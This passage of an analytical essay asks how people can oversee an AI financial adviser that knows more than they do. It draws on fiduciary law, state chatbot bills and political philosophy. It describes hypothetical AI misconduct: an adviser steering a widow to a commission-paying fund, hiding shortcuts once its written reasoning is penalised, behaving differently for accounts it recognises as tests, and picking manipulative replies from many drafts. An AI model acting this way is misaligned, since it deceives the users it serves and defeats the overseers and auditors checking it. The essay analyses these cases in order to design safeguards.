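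This doesn't contradict the other studies, because a search for errors needs only one reviewer to notice a problem, whereas in a vote the majority can outvote the one who is right. But someone still has to decide which of the reported problems are real. The 11 systems in Litvak's results made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

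*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a separate comparison, in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The best human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often, but they raised more significant issues. The scientists could judge the criticisms because they knew the field. The widow would need help from an expert like them, or an objection simple enough to check herself.

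Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and none of the systems asked about it. The widow's main fear about her adviser's analysis is that it leaves something out. She could ask a reviewer what a complete analysis should contain before showing it the adviser's version, and then look for gaps. This remedy is plausible, but Litvak didn't test it.

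### Looking inside the adviser

A judge might also learn from how the adviser reached its answer. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the widow's adviser wrote that it had skipped the tax calculation to save time, even a judge with no expertise could see the problem. This evidence is useful only as long as the model has no incentive to leave such things out.

A developer who penalises what a model writes gives it an incentive to hide shortcuts. In October, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported for Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that penalising written reasoning hid shortcuts.

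An AI adviser's written reasoning is its report on itself, like a guardian's accounts. A developer who rewards reports that show no problems will tend to get them whether or not the AI's work has improved. A company that wants to use the reasoning as evidence therefore has to tolerate reasoning it dislikes.

A model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, is harder to interpret but does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic has found that Claude's internal activity can contain information that never appears in its output, and has trained Claude to translate that activity into readable text. The company says that such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

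A fluent translation can be wrong, and a reader who sees only the text can't tell. Translations could still be useful for choosing which answers to examine more closely, for instance when a translation mentions a commission that the recommendation leaves out. The widow can't inspect her adviser's internal activity herself, so she would have to rely on the adviser's developer to inspect it and tell her what it found.

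## Fiduciary duties for AI assistants and their developers

The widow has dealt with her AI adviser's developer only through its product, but the developer is a third party to all the advice she receives. It trained the adviser, decides what the adviser remembers, can change it overnight and may earn money from what it recommends.

When people have to trust someone they cannot check, the law often makes the stronger party a fiduciary, with duties of loyalty and care. Several scholars want to extend these duties to the companies behind AI assistants.

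### Why the stronger party owes duties

A patient usually can't tell whether an operation was necessary, even afterwards. Balkin (2016), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, explains that an ordinary contract isn't enough because clients lack the knowledge and skill to monitor doctors and lawyers, who also encourage their clients to trust them. According to Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fiduciary duties therefore go beyond the specific terms of the contract. Clients who need a lawyer usually don't know enough to list in advance everything the lawyer must not do.

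*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) distinguishes four duties, though some writers treat good faith as part of loyalty. Loyalty means putting the beneficiary's interests ahead of one's own and those of third parties. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from is disloyal even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision free of that conflict. Care means using competent, informed judgement, so a trustee can't excuse a loss by saying she never looked into the investment.

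Good faith concerns the purposes for which the fiduciary uses her power. A trustee breaches it if she lets her ideology drive her choices, even if she invests competently and profitably. Candour means telling the beneficiary the important facts at the start and again when they change. It may be the least settled of the four duties. Dibadj, writing about company directors, calls the duty "painfully unclear" and the case law sparse.

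### Lange's argument

Lange starts with the discretion a developer keeps after people begin using its assistant. The developer continues to make choices about the assistant's training, personality and memory, and these affect users' judgement, mental health and time. Users can't check those choices because they can't see the training data or the test results. They can change their settings or leave, but neither protects them from decisions made for reasons unrelated to their welfare. Over months, they also come to rely on the assistant as they tell it more about themselves and build habits around it.

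Besides meeting these three conditions, a fiduciary must have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest. Employers have discretion over matters central to their employees' welfare, but this alone does not make them fiduciaries. Lange argues that developers give this undertaking through design, because an assistant built to give advice or support expresses concern for the user and presents itself as acting for them. Fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even when the contract disclaims them, so the developer owes all four duties.

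The duties are more or less demanding depending on what the assistant is for, how much it invites people to disclose and how long they are meant to use it. Lange thinks the duties apply to a general-purpose assistant if someone uses it for months and gives it custom instructions and personal details. The argument may not cover models that people run on their own computers.

The undertaking is the most doubtful step in the argument. A shop assistant is attentive too, but nobody expects the shop to put its customers' interests before its own. The widow's adviser is more like an accountant, because it has her tax returns and she consults it about every large decision. The argument is weaker for someone who uses a chatbot mostly for recipes. Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing but does not say exactly where it begins, so many developers could not tell whether they were fiduciaries.

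### What developers would have to do

Loyalty limits what developers may train their assistants to achieve. Lange accepts training on signals that users have benefited. Satisfaction ratings are less reliable, and relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Training an assistant to keep people subscribed or spending is a conflict of interest from the start.

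A developer that can eliminate such a conflict must do so. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, which means keeping it from shaping the developer's judgement, and if it can't, it must stop the activity. To neutralise conflicts, Lange would separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. Independent reviewers would examine the training, and the company would record the basis for its decisions and who was responsible for them. Lange concedes that this may not work while the model is trained partly to maximise engagement.

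The duty of care would require developers to look for harm that builds up too slowly for users to notice. Someone reading one exchange at a time can't see a delusion growing over months, but it may show up in data from many users. Developers would need thresholds that catch gradual change as well as emergencies, and written plans for what to do when those are crossed. Reviewers with no commercial tie to the company would check the monitoring and any claim that it costs too much, and could publish their findings. Lange acknowledges a drawback, which is that the company would watch its users more closely.

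Under the duty of candour, an assistant should not express commitments that its developer won't keep. Users should get notice of important changes, the reasons for them, time to leave and, where possible, a copy of their history. Lange cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that after an undisclosed update changed how the companion chatbot Replika behaved, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold.

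Good faith covers a case that the other duties miss. Suppose a developer makes its assistant disagree with people more often because the developer thinks this is good for them. It expects to lose engagement, and it announces the change and its reasons beforehand. Lange thinks users can still object because they never authorised the company to decide how they ought to be advised. The developer should justify such a change especially carefully, consider a setting that lets users choose, and record its reasons. Established users should have a say where feasible. The developer may make changes to comply with the law or prevent abuse if that is the real reason.

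Lange treats sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as a breach of candour that the developer has to correct. But good faith restricts changes like making an assistant less agreeable. A setting that preserved the old behaviour would respect people's choices, but it would probably appeal most to those who depend on the flattery. Guardians face the same conflict between a person's best interests and their will and preferences.

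### Starting from the chatbot's conduct

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar conclusion from how chatbots behave. Erickson argues that a chatbot designed to act like a human adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities, but accepts that the legal duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it. A chatbot with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, eliminate it or refuse to answer. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the chatbot would have to say so when someone asked about small-business loans. It would also protect private information, admit uncertainty and gently challenge harmful impulses, but could still answer a question about vaping.

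Outsiders can check this more easily than anything in Lange's scheme, because anyone can ask a chatbot about loans and see whether the disclosure appears. But a chatbot could make every required disclosure and still have learned in training to favour whatever keeps people paying. Lange argues that correcting the output leaves the developer's conflict of interest in place. *AI loyalty* (2020), by Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, was more optimistic. It suggested that an AI assistant could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer because it has no salary or pride to protect. That may be true of the software, but its developer still has revenue to protect.

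Both 2026 proposals draw on Balkin's idea of an information fiduciary, someone whose relationship with another person gives them special duties regarding that person's information. Balkin argued that many online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because they encourage trust and keep their operations secret from users, who couldn't monitor them anyway. The companies' duties might be narrower than a doctor's. He was mainly concerned with privacy, and with rules that would survive a free-speech challenge under the US Constitution. Lange and Erickson extend the duties to the advice itself, which matters to the widow because an adviser could keep her information private and still sell her a bad fund.

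### Users and shareholders

The best-known objection is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019), which uses Facebook as its example. Khan and Pozen argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Advertisers were Facebook's only paying customers, so it had little economic reason to put users first. Unlike doctors and lawyers, it gave people access to a network rather than individual judgements, and most of its users did not know how it classified them. Khan and Pozen feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would make legislators complacent about the companies' power.

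In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2020) replied that the conflict of duties is illusory. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. Directors could therefore be liable for deliberately ignoring a statute that made their company owe duties to its users, even if ignoring it was profitable. Tuch added that financial firms have long worked under fiduciary duties despite similar conflicts of interest.

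In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue that Delaware law already requires directors to manage responsibly the personal data their company depends on. They consider this a partial answer to Khan and Pozen. But directors owe that duty to the company, so it gives users no claim of their own.

Tuch has the stronger legal argument, but directors who obey a duty to users still have an incentive to look for the interpretation that costs the company least. Serwin and colleagues mention that a single privacy change by Apple was expected to cost Meta, Facebook's owner, about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. With that much at stake, companies would contest the wording of a loyalty statute.

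Parts of the objection apply less well to AI advisers. The widow's adviser does give individual judgements, needs her financial details to do so, and charges her a subscription. A developer funded by subscriptions has less reason to betray her than one funded by commissions, though it still wants her to keep paying.

### The widow's fund

The fund that the adviser recommended for the widow's £400,000 costs her £4,000 a year more than a similar one and earns the developer £2,000 a year in commission. The law on presumed influence might let her undo the purchase afterwards, but fiduciary duties would bind the developer before she bought anything. Lange's four duties would work roughly as follows here.

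| Duty | Would forbid | Would require |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Letting the £2,000 affect the recommendation | Refusing the commission |
| Care | Recommending a fund without comparing charges | Checking across all customers whether recommended funds cost more than similar ones |
| Candour | Mentioning the commission only in the terms of service | Telling her before she invests that the developer earns £2,000 a year and that a similar fund would cost her £4,000 less |
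| Good faith | Dropping cheap funds from the adviser's list "for safety" when the real reason is the commission | Recording the real reason for any such change and keeping it for later review |

Erickson would let the developer keep a commission it disclosed, unless the conflict was serious enough to justify refusing to answer. Disclosure alone would probably do little for the widow, who has followed every recommendation for two years. Lange's rule is stricter because a developer can easily turn down a commission. Paying the £2,000 to the widow would also remove the developer's gain, but her fund would still cost £2,000 a year more than the cheaper one, so the duty of care would still be in question.

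Lange considers engagement harder to deal with than a human financial adviser's commission, because the commission is separate from the advice. But an AI adviser's commission may not be separate from its advice. If the developer trained the adviser to increase sales revenue, it may keep favouring expensive funds after the commissions stop. The developer would then have to test it and perhaps retrain it.

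### What the law requires so far

Some developers may already owe these duties. American investment advisers are fiduciaries, and Benthall and Shekman note that fiduciary duties apply to technology companies in some regulated sectors. General-purpose chatbots are different. Erickson wrote in 2026 that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. The idea of an information fiduciary is older, but the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, part of a 2019 debate on Khan and Pozen's essay, noted that no court had yet recognised one under the common law.

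American states have been legislating quickly, but mostly about other risks. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in their *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by March. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four common themes in the laws that 12 states had passed by September, and a general duty of loyalty was not among them. The four were telling people they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

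The closest provisions mostly protect children. Several of the 12 laws restrict emotional manipulation of minors, and in October New York enacted limits on features such as flattery and simulated emotion for users under 18 (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). Utah restricts advertising inside some chatbot conversations. Most of these laws would give the 78-year-old widow little beyond a notice that her adviser is not human, and many might not cover a financial adviser at all.

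The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026) would impose a duty of loyalty on chatbot companies. It would forbid them to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests, or that influence users towards results against those interests. The bill went to a Senate committee in May. Legislators tabled *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), which would have added a similar duty to another bill.

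The Senate bill would probably cover the widow's fund, but someone would have to show that buying it was against her interests. On Lange's account, the conflict is itself a breach, even if the fund does well. A lighter duty may be easier to enact, though. Richards and Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), suggest that a duty of loyalty could be substantial but less demanding than a full fiduciary duty.

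A New Jersey bill introduced in October takes a different approach and would treat chatbots as consumer products, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). Companies could be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. A user would not have to prove disloyalty, but she would have to have been injured and know about the injury.

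### Who would notice a breach?

Fiduciary duties do little if nobody can detect a breach. Guardians are fiduciaries too, and some stole for years because no one checked their accounts. A widow who relies on an AI adviser is even less likely to catch its developer breaching a duty to her, since a recommendation influenced by a commission can look exactly like an honest one.

Lange's strict view of conflicts would help a regulator, who would have to prove only that the developer had an interest in the outcome and had not dealt with it, not that the adviser gave the widow bad advice. Fund managers and developers both have records of commissions, so the regulator could check what developers declare by asking fund managers whom they pay. A conflict that arises in training is harder to find, because the evidence is inside the company.

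Testing can reveal some of these effects. For example, an adviser might recommend the expensive fund to 30% of customers when there is no commission and to 36% when there is one. A tester who asked 20 questions under each condition would expect a difference of about one recommendation, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions under each, the expected difference is 60 recommendations, almost three times the standard error of about 21. Regulators could afford such a test, but they would need the developer to switch off the commission, and the developer could make the adviser behave differently for accounts it recognised as tests.

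The North Carolina bill would give officials some of the access they need. They could examine a chatbot's source code and models and test its responses, and the company would need an outside audit every year. But these provisions apply only to chatbots that deal substantially with health information, so they would not cover the widow's adviser. The bill would also make companies remove identifying details from conversations before storing them, which protects privacy but could make one person's gradual decline harder to notice.

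The safeguards Lange proposes depend partly on the company. The company would write the audit trail, as a guardian writes the accounts, and might choose and pay the reviewers. Lange warns that developers may use such measures to claim compliance while leaving the conflict of interest in place. A regulator or court could reduce this risk by appointing the reviewers and letting them choose which records to see.

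Penalties also have to allow for breaches that nobody finds. If the developer earns £2,000 a year from each of 10,000 customers, it makes £20 million a year. If it has a one in ten chance of being caught and only has to repay that money, it can expect to keep £18 million. The penalty would have to be at least ten times the gain to make the breach unprofitable on average.

A penalty that large may be more than the company can pay. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company facing claims that its products contributed to teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The advocacy group expects Character.AI's technology to remain in use under licence. The North Carolina bill would require health chatbot companies to carry professional liability insurance, which could provide some money for injured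 users if the company failed. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the chatbot before anyone was hurt.

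## Where the comparison with guardianship holds and where it breaks

Audits, penalties and independent reviews all depend on someone who can tell good help from bad. In guardianship, that person is usually a judge, who can read the guardian's accounts even if the adult under guardianship cannot. Whether these safeguards would work for AI advisers depends on how similar relying on an AI is to relying on a guardian, and on who could do the judge's job.

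### What carries over

Adults with guardians or supporters and ordinary users of advanced AI both rely on information that a helper selected. Neither group can tell a bad recommendation from a good one by reading it. The helper also writes much of the record that anyone else would use to check the helper's work. Their reliance grows in small, sensible steps, and they have trouble noticing how far it has gone.

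None of this depends on why the person knows less than the helper. Safeguards that limit the helper's power therefore carry over well. For example, bank records can go straight to a third person, and someone other than the helper can choose the reviewer. Safeguards that begin by assessing the person's condition carry over badly, because a doctor who examined the widow would find nothing wrong with her.

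When an AI adviser comes to know more than the person it advises, it is because the adviser has improved, not because she has declined. Nobody therefore has grounds for taking the decision away from her, and she may have years to set terms, although no diagnosis will prompt her to do so.

Guardianship assumes that most adults can manage their own affairs and so can supervise help for the few who can't. But an AI adviser that understands care costs better than the widow probably also understands them better than her daughter, her solicitor and the judge who would hear a complaint. The judge can still give the developer orders, but may not recognise when they are needed.

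When one model advises many people, its mistakes can do more harm but also be easier to find. If a thousand human advisers have one client each and are wrong 5% of the time, they will mislead about 50 people on any given question. A single model with the same error rate might mislead all thousand clients on one question and none on the next nineteen. If it tells every widow in a town to sell in the same spring, the advice will also push down the prices it was based on. But comparing thousands of clients' accounts may reveal a bias that nobody could see in one.

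The most useful difference is that people can experiment on an AI adviser. Nobody can ask a daughter the same question a thousand times, changing only her inheritance and wiping her memory in between. Such tests are routine with software, and a developer who finds a fault can correct it for every user at once. However, the developer controls the copies, and testing one version may reveal little about the next.

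### Should those who know best decide?

When one party knows more than everyone else, the problem starts to resemble one that the political scientist Robert Dahl also called guardianship. He used the word differently, to mean rule by a small group with superior knowledge and virtue, as in Plato's *Republic*. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, Dahl (1985) argued that such rulers would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to put the public good above their own. Experts on nuclear weapons had only the technical knowledge, and it was least useful for the hardest choices.

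He gave the example of a flu that will kill 600 people if nothing is done. One programme will save 200 of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average, so medical knowledge can't settle which to choose. Most people choose the first programme, but when researchers describe the same outcomes in different words, most choose the second. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

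Dahl also objected that Plato's guardians would keep their power permanently, whereas people who delegate a decision can take it back. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to choose such rulers or remove the unsuitable ones.

AI weakens Dahl's case against guardianship where it concerns knowledge. Dahl proposed that anyone claiming a general science of government should explain their policies in a dozen fields to experts in each. He was confident that they would fail, but a leading AI model might now do well. His point about trade-offs still holds. A widow can use a better forecast to judge how likely she is to run out of money if she moves to the coast, but not whether being near her sister is worth that risk. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. That is a good reason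 to ask those people for advice, but a weaker reason to let them decide.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule. A doctor's right to treat a patient, for example, comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He explained in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he meant this as a real question, because some bosses have a good answer to it.

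Estlund also argues that nobody can consent without realising it, because the point of consent is to let people decide whether to come under an authority. When the widow chose to use the adviser, she agreed only to receive advice. If small steps over two years have turned that advice into decisions she merely signs, she never agreed to the current arrangement.

*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Jason Brennan's reply to Estlund that the fallacy applies only to someone who thinks expertise is sufficient for power. Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. That argument has some force where mistakes affect everybody, as in elections and perhaps in decisions about developing AI, but much less when a widow is deciding about her own house.

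Joseph Raz gives expertise a larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by following their own judgement. In a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz says the authority's directive then replaces those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz excludes matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

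This divides the widow's decision sensibly. She wants her money to last, and will probably do better by following the adviser on bonds and tax than by working them out herself. She has more reason to decide for herself where she lives and with whom. But she needs to know that the adviser qualifies as an authority. It may have done well on electricity tariffs, but it will be ten years before anyone can check its forecast of her care costs.

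Philip Pettit holds that even a kind master dominates. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises his view that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone does. If the adviser can move the widow's savings whenever it judges best, and she has no effective way to contest this, it dominates her even if every transfer is wise. A cap on transfers would reduce its power over her.

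### Checks that fail together

Rost argues that all these theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank fits that assumption, so if one check on it is weak, the others can still work. Its reasoning may be hard to follow, but its governor has to answer legislators' questions, politicians can replace the governor, and legislators can tell, with help from staff economists, whether the bank is meeting its inflation target.

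Now suppose the overseers can't evaluate the institution's performance. They learn nothing from its published reasons, can't judge its answers to their questions and don't know when it deserves a penalty. These checks worked independently when the gap in knowledge was small, but now they all fail for the same reason.

Checks that depend on the same overseers could all miss a fault far more often than independent checks would, as an invented example shows. If three independent checks each catch a serious fault 70% of the time, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Suppose instead that all three depend on the same overseers, who understand the matter in three cases out of four. Each check catches 90% of faults when the overseers understand the matter and 10% when they don't. Each still catches 70% overall, but all three now miss the fault about 18% of the time (0.75 × 0.1³ + 0.25 × 0.9³).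 Testing each check separately would not reveal the difference.

Part of Rost's argument is true by definition, because Rost defines a radical gap as one that degrades the checks that work under smaller gaps. Whether any real gap is that large is a factual question, and Rost's main example, an AI system with binding authority over some part of government, is hypothetical. The example also assumes a single system. Rost accepts that several systems with different aims might check one another, although current models share many of their mistakes.

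The argument also applies only to reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it, not to reasoning that is merely secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but not to let it determine a sentence. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, and its developer's claim of trade secrecy was all that kept outsiders from inspecting it. The widow's adviser is probably closer to COMPAS than to Rost's example, since an actuary with enough time could follow its forecast. AI research that people have largely handed over to AI may be closer to Rost's example.

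Some checks don't require anyone to evaluate the advice. A bank can enforce a cap on transfers without knowing whether a transfer is wise. A six-month permission expires however clever the adviser is. These limits fail if the adviser can tamper with them or talk people into lifting them, but they don't weaken just because the widow understands less. Rost's argument therefore works well against checks on the quality of advice and less well against limits on the adviser's power, which is a reason to rely more on limits as the gap in knowledge widens.

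People may remove the limits themselves. Rost describes legislatures that see an AI system perform well and hand it another area of policy, each time by a proper vote. The widow could raise the cap every year for the same reason.

### The case for deferring

Judges already settle disputes between experts whose work they could not do themselves. In a dispute over an amputation, a judge can ask which surgeon examined the patient, who has a stake in the answer and who conceded points under questioning. If the evidence is still evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. Estlund similarly argues that jury verdicts bind people even when they are wrong, partly because testimony, cross-examination and deliberation make trials better than chance at finding the truth. People can recognise that trials are reliable in this way without knowing who is guilty.

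So overseers can know less than the experts they oversee, as long as those experts will expose one another's mistakes. Two surgeons from different hospitals will often do this, but two copies of one AI model may not. In experiments with judges weaker than the AI models, arguments from AI critics have helped only some of the time. A court can also draw on other surgeons' decades of experience with an operation, while an AI adviser may have a track record of only a few months.

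In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes how he handles this problem. When an AI model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as proof, because their errors are not independent. He then reads the argument critically himself, which the widow can't do with her adviser's forecast.

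It can still be rational for her to defer. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes the simplest argument, that mixing your own judgement with a more accurate source's will usually leave you less accurate than the source, so you should adopt its view outright. Lange rejects this because the source may have missed something you know, and because people who abandon their own reasons may be unable to notice when the source goes wrong.

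Lange proposes that people defer to an AI system by default but reconsider when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when evidence emerges of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have reasons that the system probably did not consider.

The widow can judge her own reasons better than anyone, since only she knows what it was like to share a house with her sister. But she needs other people to publish where tests show the adviser is reliable and to look for bias across many users. In practice, under Lange's rule she would follow the adviser most of the time, and she often couldn't identify the exceptions alone.

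That is still far from rule by Dahl's permanent guardians, as long as she can stop deferring. Rost points out that a formal power to override means little without the practical ability to use it. If the adviser holds her only records and she no longer knows how to pay a bill, cancelling the service would leave her helpless. To be able to stop, she needs copies of her records, another available adviser and someone who could run her affairs for a month.

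### Persuaded or captured?

Suppose the widow, healthy and clear-headed, has refused to sell for thirty years. After a month of conversations with her adviser, she wants to sell. Her daughter can't tell whether her mother was persuaded, meaning that she found good reasons to change her mind, or captured, meaning that she now wants whatever the adviser steers her towards.

The widow's own opinion doesn't settle the question, because she would defend the decision in either case. The fact that she would have been appalled a month ago doesn't settle it either, because people who learn something important often reach views they once rejected.

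The transcript may not reveal the answer either. The adviser could draft ten replies to each of her messages, all true and all things an honest adviser might write, and send the one most likely to make her sell. Her daughter could read every reply it sent and find nothing to object to. The manipulation lies in the selection, and the transcript doesn't include the other nine drafts.

It helps here that people can copy an AI adviser. An investigator with the same version could return to each point in the conversation and generate nine new replies. If the adviser had not been selecting replies that favour selling, its actual reply would be the most favourable of the ten about one time in ten. The probability of that happening five times in a row by chance would be 1 in 100,000. But this test detects only selection. If training has tilted the whole model towards selling, all ten replies will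 tend to favour selling and the one it sent will look typical.

The investigator would probably need AI to rate the replies and judge the arguments. A model with the same tendencies as the adviser may rate the adviser's case as convincing because it would have produced the same case. The daughter's own assistant may have persuaded her too. Rost describes a similar regress, in which people need a standard to judge an AI system, but the system may be the only one able to assess whether that standard is good.

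The widow can reduce this problem by writing down, before the conversation begins, what would change her mind, such as a fall on the stairs or a repair bill above £40,000. If a surveyor then finds £60,000 of damage to the roof and she decides to sell, she was probably persuaded, because the reason was hers and someone outside the conversation confirmed it. Her list will leave out good arguments she had never thought of, which may be the most valuable thing an adviser can offer. A reason that isn't on the list should therefore prompt more questions, but it shouldn't count against her.

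In some cases it will stay unclear whether she was captured or persuaded, and then it makes sense to avoid steps she can't undo. She could let the house for a year and rent the flat. If she was captured, she still has a home to return to, and if she was persuaded, she has lost a year and some money. The year helps only if she discusses the decision with people during it, not just with the adviser.

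### Explaining what you sign

Theoretical computer scientists are testing whether people understand the work they put their names to. The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, worry that authors can now use AI to solve important problems they don't understand. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicts that many such authors could not explain their result well or say what to study next.

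Every paper submitted for the 2027 conference therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible human author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors have made videos for STOC since 2020, at first because of the pandemic (Huiberts 2026, *The STOC Video*), but using them to test understanding is new.

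FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, relies on declarations instead. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. A declaration establishes who is to blame for a mistake but not whether that person could have noticed it, and the widow's signature has the same weakness.

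Some mathematicians and philosophers think understanding matters more than the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, reply that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, also treat human understanding as part of what makes something a proof. This is a weak objection to the results, because a theorem can be true even if nobody understands its proof. It is a better argument about control, since people who don't understand a result will struggle to decide what to do with it.

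The video is a fairly weak test. An author could rehearse a script written by AI, and nobody can ask a recorded speaker questions. It also doesn't seem to have deterred many people. STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the organisers expected. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, so they could do it. STOC will notify authors of its decisions on 1 February 2027, but even then a count of rejected talks wouldn't show how many authors had fooled the reviewers.

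The widow could take a better version of this test in ten minutes. Before signing, she would tell a friend, without the adviser's help, why she is selling, what could go wrong and what would make her stop, and the friend would ask questions. This would show whether she actually understands the decision, while England's capacity test assesses whether she is able to understand it. Failing would be a good reason not to sign that day, but it would not give anyone the right to decide for her.
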